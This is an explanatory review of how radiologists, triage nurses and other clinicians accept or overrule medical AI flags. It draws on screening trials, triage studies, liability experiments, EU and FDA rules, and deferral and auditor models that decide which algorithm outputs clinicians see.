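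This habit left more of the suspicious mammograms, and so more of the cancers, in the comparison group. A simple comparison would therefore make the software look less useful than it was. The last row of this table is calculated from the published counts:

| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms tagged normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women whose mammograms were not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 |

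Among all women, cancer detection was only slightly higher in the AI group, but among women without a "normal" tag it was 25% higher. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read the images, and gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

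The adjustment matters even more for recalls. Before adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 women compared with 38.4. After adjustment, its rate was slightly lower, at 37.4 compared with 38.3. Adjusting for the tags alone should have widened the gap, since the AI group had fewer suspicious mammograms. The reversal therefore probably arose because radiologists who recall more women also used the software more. This explanation is plausible, but the finding that the software did not increase recalls depends on it.

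The researchers also checked their method on a placebo comparison, in which the true effect should be zero. The estimated difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This makes the gain in detection more credible, but the interval is too wide to rule out a modest bias.

### Reopening cases that two readers had cleared

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Nobody saw the software's result until routine reading and any arbitration had finished. If the software flagged a woman for recall whom the readers had cleared, two or three arbitrators looked at her mammogram again. They reviewed 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of those 11 had already been through arbitration before this review.

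The arbitrators rejected the other 96% of the software's recalls. In just over half of the rejected cases, they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, and in another 30% the marked area had benign features. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the reviews and recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 17% of the women whose reviews took one to two minutes. Doubtful cases take longer to judge, so the extra time did not necessarily cause the recalls. Quick reviews were not always careless, since three of the 11 cancers came from the quickest ones.

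The German radiologists accepted nearly half of their prompts, but that doesn't mean they were more open to the software than the Aberdeen arbitrators were. The two groups were responding to very different flags:

| | PRAIM | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the software challenged a clear reading | 2,233 | 1,345 |
| Share of women screened | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Led to a recall | 24% | 4% |
| Led to a cancer diagnosis | 9% | 0.8% |

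In Germany, the threshold for a prompt was high, and the other radiologist might also have been suspicious. In Aberdeen, the threshold was much lower and at least two people had already considered the case, so a flag was much weaker evidence of cancer. It therefore made sense to reject most flags. A hospital that judges its staff by how often they override the software could easily conclude that they distrust it when the threshold is simply low.

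Other centres show radiologists the software's result at a different stage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a procedure in which two radiologists read each mammogram without the software's result. A risk score of 10 from the software is enough to send the case to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists can see that result.

### Nurses who disagree with a suggested urgency level

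In emergency triage, the nurse's decision stands, and no panel settles disagreements. In the journal NEJM AI, Taylor and colleagues studied the triage software at the three American departments that Levin and colleagues later analysed. According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses recorded whether they agreed with each suggested level and then assigned their own.

Nurses who often agreed with the software were generally more accurate than the software alone, while those who agreed with it less often were always less accurate than it. This may suggest that the second group should have followed the software more often.

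The same pattern could appear even if every nurse ignored the software. Suppose that patients are either urgent or not, that the software is right 80% of the time, and that two nurses ignore it. One nurse is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the better nurse will agree with it 74% of the time and the weaker nurse 56%, because a nurse who is right more often will more often match software that is usually right. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses in the high-agreement group may have had better clinical judgement, which would also have helped them to see when the software was wrong.

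The change across all nurses is better evidence of an effect. After the launch, they became better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care. They also sorted patients differently, as the figures from Levin and colleagues show:

| Urgency level assigned | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (high) | 27% | 25% |
| 3 (middle) | 49% | 40% |
| 4–5 (low) | 24% | 35% |

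Moving so many patients to the low levels could have been dangerous, but the nurses' better detection of critical illness suggests that they mostly moved the right ones. Nurses in the three American departments also placed a smaller share of patients in the high levels than before, although a common worry is that triage software will escalate too many patients. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, projected from exploratory modelling that such software might prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits but cause 45 to 120 unnecessary escalations.

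Patients also moved through the departments faster. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software. The time savings were largest for the sickest patients, whose wait for transfer to critical care fell by more than two hours.

Levin and colleagues say the shorter stays made room for 9.6% more visits. But in their own model, 5% shorter stays make room for only about 5% more patients, so the rest of the increase probably had other causes. The launches took place between May 2021 and April 2023, when demand may have been recovering from the pandemic. The comparison was not randomised, and seasonal changes could have affected it. Taylor and colleagues also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it isn't known whether the nurses' better sorting improved patients' health.

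### When overruling is a mistake

A later cancer diagnosis does not prove that the person who overruled the software made a mistake. The clearest errors in the London study are the 13 cases in which arbitrators overruled the software on a cancer that the original screening had found, because at least one reader had seen something suspicious on the same images. Arbitrators also made such errors in the human arm, where they reviewed only human opinions and dismissed 26 cancers that the original screening had found.

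Interval and next-round cancers are harder to judge because some may have been too small to see at screening, or not there yet. The specialists who marked their positions on the old mammograms had an advantage over the arbitrators, since they knew that the woman had cancer and could often consult the later images that showed it.

Radiologists can disagree about whether a scan shows cancer even when the cancer has been confirmed. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 14 radiologists to examine 26 cancers on which a commercial AI system and at least one earlier reader had disagreed. Humans had missed 11 of these. The radiologists rated those 11 as very visible in only 26% of their assessments, and as very likely malignant in 32%. They also agreed poorly with one another, scoring below 0.40 on a scale where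 1 is perfect agreement. The cancers that humans had missed were not especially small, with a median size of 21 mm, compared with 9 mm for those the software had missed. With so few cases, and no information about the patients, the study can't show how many missed cancers a careful reader should have caught. It does suggest that many of the disagreements would have remained even if the software had marked the cancer in the right place.

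It is fairer to judge arbitrators by all the flags they overruled than by only those that turned out to be cancer. In London, they overruled the software on about 2,400 women, of whom 93 (4%) received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with 20% of the women recalled in the AI arm. Recalling every woman they cleared would have meant testing about 26 women for each one with cancer. In about four in ten of the cancer cases, the tests would have started from the wrong place, although a full assessment might have found the cancer anyway. Most screening programmes would probably not accept that, so the overruling was reasonable as a general policy.

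Individual decisions can still be poor when the general policy is sound. A single box around a new finding probably carried a much higher risk than one of several boxes around tissue that had not changed in three years. If the software used earlier images and showed a score for each box, as Warren and colleagues suggest, arbitrators might save some of the 93 without recalling thousands of other women.

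In PRAIM, German radiologists rejected 1,156 of the AI's prompts. The women concerned had no further tests unless the other radiologist suspected cancer, so when the results were published, nobody knew how many of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow them for two to three years to see how many were diagnosed between screenings or at the next one.

Even that will not fully settle which rejections were mistakes, because screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. With the software, the adjusted detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancer rose proportionally much less, from 4.8 to 5.2. Some of the early cancers would have become dangerous, and finding those sooner is a benefit. For a woman whose cancer would never have progressed, rejecting the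 prompt may have spared her unnecessary treatment, even if a diagnosis at her next screening makes the rejection look like an error.

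## Who may overrule the algorithm, and who is liable

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse there, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys weren't keeping up, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding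 fluid.

This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the woman. She may well have had sepsis, since Hart objected to the treatment and not to the alarm. The software only raised the alarm, which the protocol and the charge nurse turned into an order for fluids. A more accurate algorithm might have raised the same alarm and led to the same argument.

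Three people could have stopped the fluids. The charge nurse could have withdrawn the instruction, but treated the alert as settling the matter. Hart could refuse to carry it out, at the risk of seeming insubordinate, but only a doctor could order a different treatment. The doctor, who happened to be within earshot, acted on the same grounds Hart had given. In the American ward trial described earlier, doctors who feared overloading a patient gave less fluid than the protocol recommended, whereas a nurse acting on the same judgement had to defy a superior.

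Protocols can also determine how staff spend their time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, which would be a lower share than for most of the sepsis alerts covered so far. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which Mitchell says takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams. Both accounts can be true if nurses must check every alert but can use their own judgment about what it means.

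### What nurses say they would do

In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), Clej, Fizedean and colleagues surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The nurses read eight scenarios, such as one in which a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and rated how likely they would be to override, dismiss or modify the software's recommendation. The average total was 14.3 on a scale from 8 to 40, so most nurses did not expect to override often.

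The survey also measured alert fatigue, moral distress and psychological safety. Moral distress is the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it. Psychological safety is the belief that team members can question a decision or admit a mistake without suffering for it.

| | Day shifts only (147 nurses) | Rotating or night shifts (92 nurses) |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to override (8–40) | 13.1 | 16.2 |
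| Alert fatigue (12–60) | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| Moral distress (10–50) | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| Psychological safety (7–35) | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Work in critical care | 20% | 34% |
| Median experience | 9 years | 6 years |

Adjusting for these and other differences shrank the gap in intention to override from 3.1 points to 1.3, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (confidence interval −0.3 to 2.8). Clej and colleagues infer that shifts matter mainly because they affect fatigue, distress and sleep. That may be right, but the adjusted figures would look much the same if critical care units had both more alerts and more night work.

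Alert fatigue had the strongest association with intention to override, which averaged 9.4 in the least fatigued third of nurses and 18.9 in the most fatigued third. Part of this link comes from the questionnaire, because one statement used to measure fatigue was "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them". A nurse who agrees with that will probably also expect to dismiss alerts in the scenarios.

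Nurses who reported more psychological safety were less inclined to override. A nurse who can easily ask a colleague about a doubtful alert may have less need to dismiss it alone. The scale does not distinguish between quietly clicking "dismiss" and refusing openly, as Hart did in the Nevada case, which took some courage. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between fatigue and intention to override, and this indirect link was more than three times as strong in teams with low psychological safety as in teams with high.

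Because each nurse answered the survey only once, it can show which attitudes go together but not which came first. Fatigue may lead nurses to distrust alerts, or distrust may make the alerts more tiring. Clej and colleagues also had no logs of what the nurses did. They didn't know whether the nurses' alerts were usually right, so the 27% of nurses they labelled "over-trusting" may not have trusted the software too much. Only 47 of the 239 nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, and some of the others may have been describing their views of AI in general.

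### Blame for ignoring a flag

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one of two invented cases, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. Participants read different accounts of what the software had found. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, which used a similar case and varied how many times the radiologist had read the scan.

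| Version of the brain-bleed case | Mock jurors who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| No software involved | 56% |
| Software also missed the bleed | 50% |
| Software also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| Software found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| **2026 experiment** | |
| Software found the bleed, radiologist read the scan once, after the flag | nearly 75% |
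| Software found the bleed, radiologist read the scan before and after the flag | 53% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but it looked much worse when the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Most of that difference disappeared if the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI. Hospitals could therefore reduce their doctors' legal risk by having them read each scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. This would take up reading time, and it is less clear whether it would help patients, because Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of reading affected radiologists' accuracy.

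Real lawsuits would probably give jurors a similarly one-sided view, because they begin with a patient who came to harm. In the London breast screening study, only about one in 26 of the flags that arbitrators overruled involved cancer. If this had happened in routine care, only the women with cancer would have had a reason to sue. Their juries would have seen an ignored warning but not the far larger number of women whom the arbitrators had rightly spared further tests, so a defence lawyer would want to tell jurors about those women too.

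Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, argues that the high legal risk of wrongly disagreeing with the software discourages radiologists from disagreeing at all, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. This remains a prediction, though a plausible one, because the experiments measured jurors' verdicts, not radiologists' behaviour. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and notes that some hospitals keep the software's findings permanently with the images. A lawyer could therefore find an overruled flag years later.

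### Blame for following bad advice

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The scenarios varied in whether the hospital's software had recommended the standard dose or a non-standard one, and whether the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

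| Software's advice and doctor's response | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas lay juries usually decide such cases in the United States. All three groups gave the lowest ratings to a doctor who rejected standard advice, and so departed from both the software and normal practice. They rated accepting and rejecting non-standard advice similarly. Any difference among the American adults was probably no more than about 0.4 points, but among the much smaller group of German doctors,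 accepting could have rated up to 0.75 points higher than rejecting.

So the participants did not consider it worse to follow the software to a bad outcome than to reject its advice, and when the advice was standard they clearly preferred following it. This gives a clinician worried mainly about being sued a reason to comply. That reason may be stronger in triage, where the harm from following a false flag is often an unneeded test, while ignoring a true one can be fatal. The Nevada case is an exception, since following the protocol might have been the dangerous choice.

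Participants in these experiments each gave quick ratings of a written case about a drug dose, without hearing opposing lawyers or deliberating as a jury. The defendant in all three experiments was a doctor, so they do not show how jurors would treat a nurse who refused or obeyed a superior's order.

### When liability and staffing interact

The share of liability that doctors bear could also affect how carefully they check the software. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models a company that decides how many doctors to employ and what share of the losses from errors the doctors must pay. The doctors then choose whether to confirm the software's diagnosis, which takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time, or make their own, which takes ten minutes and is right 95% of the time. Xiao chose these figures to illustrate the model and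 did not estimate them from data.

A doctor switches to independent diagnosis when the share of losses exceeds:

extra effort of an independent diagnosis / (loss per error × gain in accuracy)

If the extra effort is valued at $60 and each error costs $2,000, the threshold is 60 / (2,000 × 0.05), or 60%. If each error costs $4,000, the threshold falls to 30%. In the main example, the company does best by setting the doctors' share at 40%, so they keep confirming the software's answers.

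The 60% figure depends on the formula considering one case at a time. A doctor who confirms 12 diagnoses an hour makes 1.2 errors an hour on average, while one who diagnoses six cases independently makes 0.3. On Xiao's figures, doctors who considered their hourly risk would switch to independent diagnosis once they bore just over 3% of the losses.

The staffing result is more robust. The company receives 50 patients an hour and employs five doctors, which is enough if each patient takes five minutes. It would need nine if the doctors made their own diagnoses. With only five, they could see 30 patients an hour, and the queue would grow by 20 every hour. Staffing would therefore make independent judgement impractical even if the company did not forbid it.

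In Xiao's model, greater liability makes doctors rely more on their own judgment, whereas Baird expects it to make radiologists defer to the software. Unlike Baird, Xiao assumes that doctors are penalized for errors regardless of what the software advised. Xiao also assumes that doctors diagnose more accurately than the software. Mock jurors, however, punished an error more when the doctor had disagreed with a correct flag. The model's incentive would also reverse if the software were more accurate than the doctor, as it was for most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

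### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* says most hospitals will probably fall into this group, and that they will also have to inform staff about the oversight requirements.

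These duties don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses, listed in Annex III of the Act. MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026 Medical Device Impact Guide* puts triage algorithms that are not certified as medical devices in the second group, so they would face the duties eight months earlier.

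The delay is partly because the technical standards that would help developers comply are late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. The duties could also change again before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from most of the Act's requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. The July amendment kept these devices in the high-risk category, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the amendment lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate existing device law.

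The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses oversight through its rules on which software it regulates. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance issued on 29 January, software avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision without dictating it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Programs that read mammograms or chest X-rays don't qualify because they analyse images. A sepsis alert probably doesn't qualify either, since the guidance treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device.

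In 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software for urgent decisions, though the result may be the same. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions did not count as mere support. The new guidance says instead that such software might not allow clinicians to review its advice independently, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. It still doesn't define "time-critical". The FDA is concerned that clinicians will over-rely on the software when they don't have time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency supports this with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. The mammography experiments described earlier provide more recent evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians, though they did not test time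 pressure.

The guidance is non-binding and mainly tells developers which products need FDA oversight. It does not give nurses more time to review alerts or the authority to refuse orders based on them.

### Using the right to override

Article 14 would require an option to disregard the software's output, but that would not have settled the argument in Nevada, because Hart was disputing a protocol with the charge nurse. If the protocol had required staff to hold the fluids and call a doctor for dialysis patients, his objection would have been part of the procedure. Such a protocol would delay treatment for some dialysis patients who need fluids quickly, so it would work best where a doctor can come within minutes.

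A doctor may be harder to find at night. Nurses on rotating and night shifts in Timișoara reported a stronger intention to override the algorithm, and clinicians at Johns Hopkins were more likely to wrongly dismiss a TREWS alert about a patient with sepsis in the evening or at night. If both patterns hold elsewhere, making alerts easier to dismiss could do harm on those shifts. A senior colleague on call could help staff avoid both dismissing correct alerts and following wrong ones.

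Overriding an alert also doesn't prevent the next one, and the nurse who overrides it usually can't change the software. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced a wearable sensor that sent alerts about patients' vital signs. Beebe says that managers had few clear answers to questions such as how quickly nurses had to respond, and that they saw the nurses who asked as resistant to technology. The hospital tried the sensor for about a year, then decided against it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

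## Dividing cases between the algorithm and its human readers

Clinicians can override a flag only if they see it. In some designs, the algorithm's score determines how many people examine a case, or whether anyone does. In others, a second model hides the algorithm's output when it is probably wrong. These designs could save staff a lot of work or spare them bad advice. But they also change which cases people see, and readers judge an image differently depending on how common disease is among the images they read.

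### One reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in south-west Sweden that compared this practice with a system in which most mammograms had one reader. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists saw the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them. For the roughly 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

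*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women. Only 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10, so radiologists did 44% fewer readings than in the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765). The trial did not time the readings, so the saving in hours could be smaller if radiologists took longer when reading alone.

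An interim analysis shows how the cancers were distributed among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

The mammograms that got two readers contained 85% of the cancers found. But the table doesn't count cancers missed on mammograms with only one reader, which is why the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings.

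### What non-inferiority establishes

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the top of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was only narrowly below. The same results would have failed with a 15% margin. Lång and colleagues chose the margin by weighing interval cancers, which are found between screenings, against workload. The margin is therefore partly a judgement about how many extra interval cancers would be acceptable in exchange for fewer readings. The confidence interval ranges from about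 six fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women than with double reading to about three more.

The trial therefore makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant, but the difference (82 interval cancers compared with 93) could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), which is encouraging, but the trial was not designed to test these differences.

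The evidence that sensitivity improved is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (P = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The gain came mostly from finding 76 more cancers at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind least likely to become dangerous, and 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. This makes it less likely that the extra cancers found with the software were mostly harmless.

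MASAI also tested scores, marks and single reading together, so it can't show which of them led to the extra cancers being found. Nor does it support dropping the second reader without the software. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit in Malmö. Most were experienced, and only those with more than two years of experience could read alone, so a centre with newer staff might not get the same results.

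### Why rare cancers are easier to miss

The MASAI researchers let radiologists see the scores partly to influence their decisions. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew cancer was likely, and to recall fewer healthy women when they knew it was unlikely. Many researchers consider this kind of influence dangerous because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Cancer is rarer still in screening, with three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

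Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether low prevalence makes readers miss more cancers in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital's screening service, too slowly to raise prevalence noticeably. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate test session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during routine work than in the test session. This is good evidence that low prevalence affects experts, because the images were the same. But recalling a healthy woman has no consequences in a test session, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

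In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists reread 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists did not know what proportion of the women had cancer. They read the images first without software and then, six weeks later, with software whose threshold suited ordinary screening.

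| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reread without software | 81% | 67% |
| Reread with software | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became readier to recall. In ordinary screening, among 1,000 women of whom six have cancer, the change from the first row to the second would mean finding about one more cancer but recalling about 300 more healthy women. However, the drop in specificity can't be attributed to prevalence alone, because the original readers were different people and had information that the study radiologists lacked, such as the women's symptoms and biopsy history.

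The software moved the radiologists back towards its own threshold. After seeing its results, the first and second readers withdrew 168 of their suspicions, 57 of which were cancers, and added only six.

### Does the effect appear when software sorts the cases?

Sorting by risk creates lists with very different cancer prevalence. In MASAI's interim figures, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 women on the double-reading list and about one in 1,000 on the single-reading list. The same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer on the first list, so it makes sense to recall women more readily there, as long as the radiologist doesn't count the evidence in the image twice. On the single-reading list, there is no second radiologist to catch a cancer that an overly relaxed reader misses.

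MASAI gives little sign of overall harm. False positives did not rise, and radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite being instructed to recall most of them. The detection rate rose, as the researchers hoped, but the marks alone could have caused the increase. Separating the effect of the scores from that of the marks would take a trial in which some radiologists read the same lists with the scores hidden. The effect of the "normal" tags in Germany's PRAIM study is similarly uncertain.

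Some programmes may go further and stop having humans read low-risk mammograms. On MASAI's interim figures, skipping mammograms scored 1 to 7 would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found. Some of those six women may have been recalled because they reported a lump, so a programme that skips these readings would need another way to respond to symptoms.

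A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested this approach. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. The prevalence effect predicts more recalls when radiologists no longer read the easy normal cases. But the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed the same, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the others.

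### Letting a second model choose who decides

MASAI used one fixed rule for all scores below 10. Deferral uses past cases to work out at which scores the clinician should decide and at which the algorithm should. CoDoC, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, is an early example. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

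1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the algorithm's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether later tests confirmed the disease.
2. For each score, estimate how often clinicians were right about people with the disease and about people without it. Few cases share any one score, so smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores.
3. Compare the clinicians' errors with those the algorithm would make at that score, and give missed cases and false alarms the weights the programme prefers.
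4. Send new cases to a clinician if their scores fall where clinicians do better. For the rest, use the algorithm's decision without a human reading.

In an invented example, 100 past cases scored just above the algorithm's threshold, and ten were cancers. The algorithm would recall all 100 women. Clinicians recalled eight of the ten with cancer and cleared 70 of the 90 without it. Deferring to clinicians would therefore miss two cancers but spare 70 women further tests. Deferring is better only if the programme considers one missed cancer less harmful than 35 unnecessary recalls.

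CoDoC does not use the image, so it treats all cases with the same score alike. Typically, the algorithm decides cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians decide those in between.

On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC had a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for double reading with arbitration. Its sensitivity was at least as high (68.3% compared with 67.6%). The average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7, which implies that about two-thirds of women would have had no human reader. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the 2022 paper imply a reduction of about 20%.

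Deferral helps only if clinicians are right often enough where the algorithm is wrong. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It improved three of them. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferral barely helped, even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases. Cases that are hard for the algorithm can also be hard for clinicians. In a newer study of mammograms, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read only the cases on which the software was uncertain. This cut their workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates, but the radiologists made more mistakes on those cases.

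The CoDoC researchers tested the system only on historical data, not in a clinic. They estimated clinicians' accuracy from readers who saw every mammogram, most of them plainly normal. If the same readers saw only the uncertain third, the prevalence effect might lead them to recall more women, and the estimates used to choose those cases would no longer be accurate.

### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

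Deferral takes some decisions away from clinicians. An auditor model leaves every decision with them but withholds the algorithm's prediction when it is likely to be wrong or very uncertain. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with records from emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. One prediction model estimated at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Another estimated at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The records supplied the clinicians' original decisions, and two rules determined how the simulated clinicians responded to a prediction:

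- They always accepted it if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. Otherwise they accepted it 20% of the time.
- They changed their decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected.

The researchers tried three auditors. This table gives the AUC for the best of them on each task:

| | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians see every prediction | Auditor hides some predictions |
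|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

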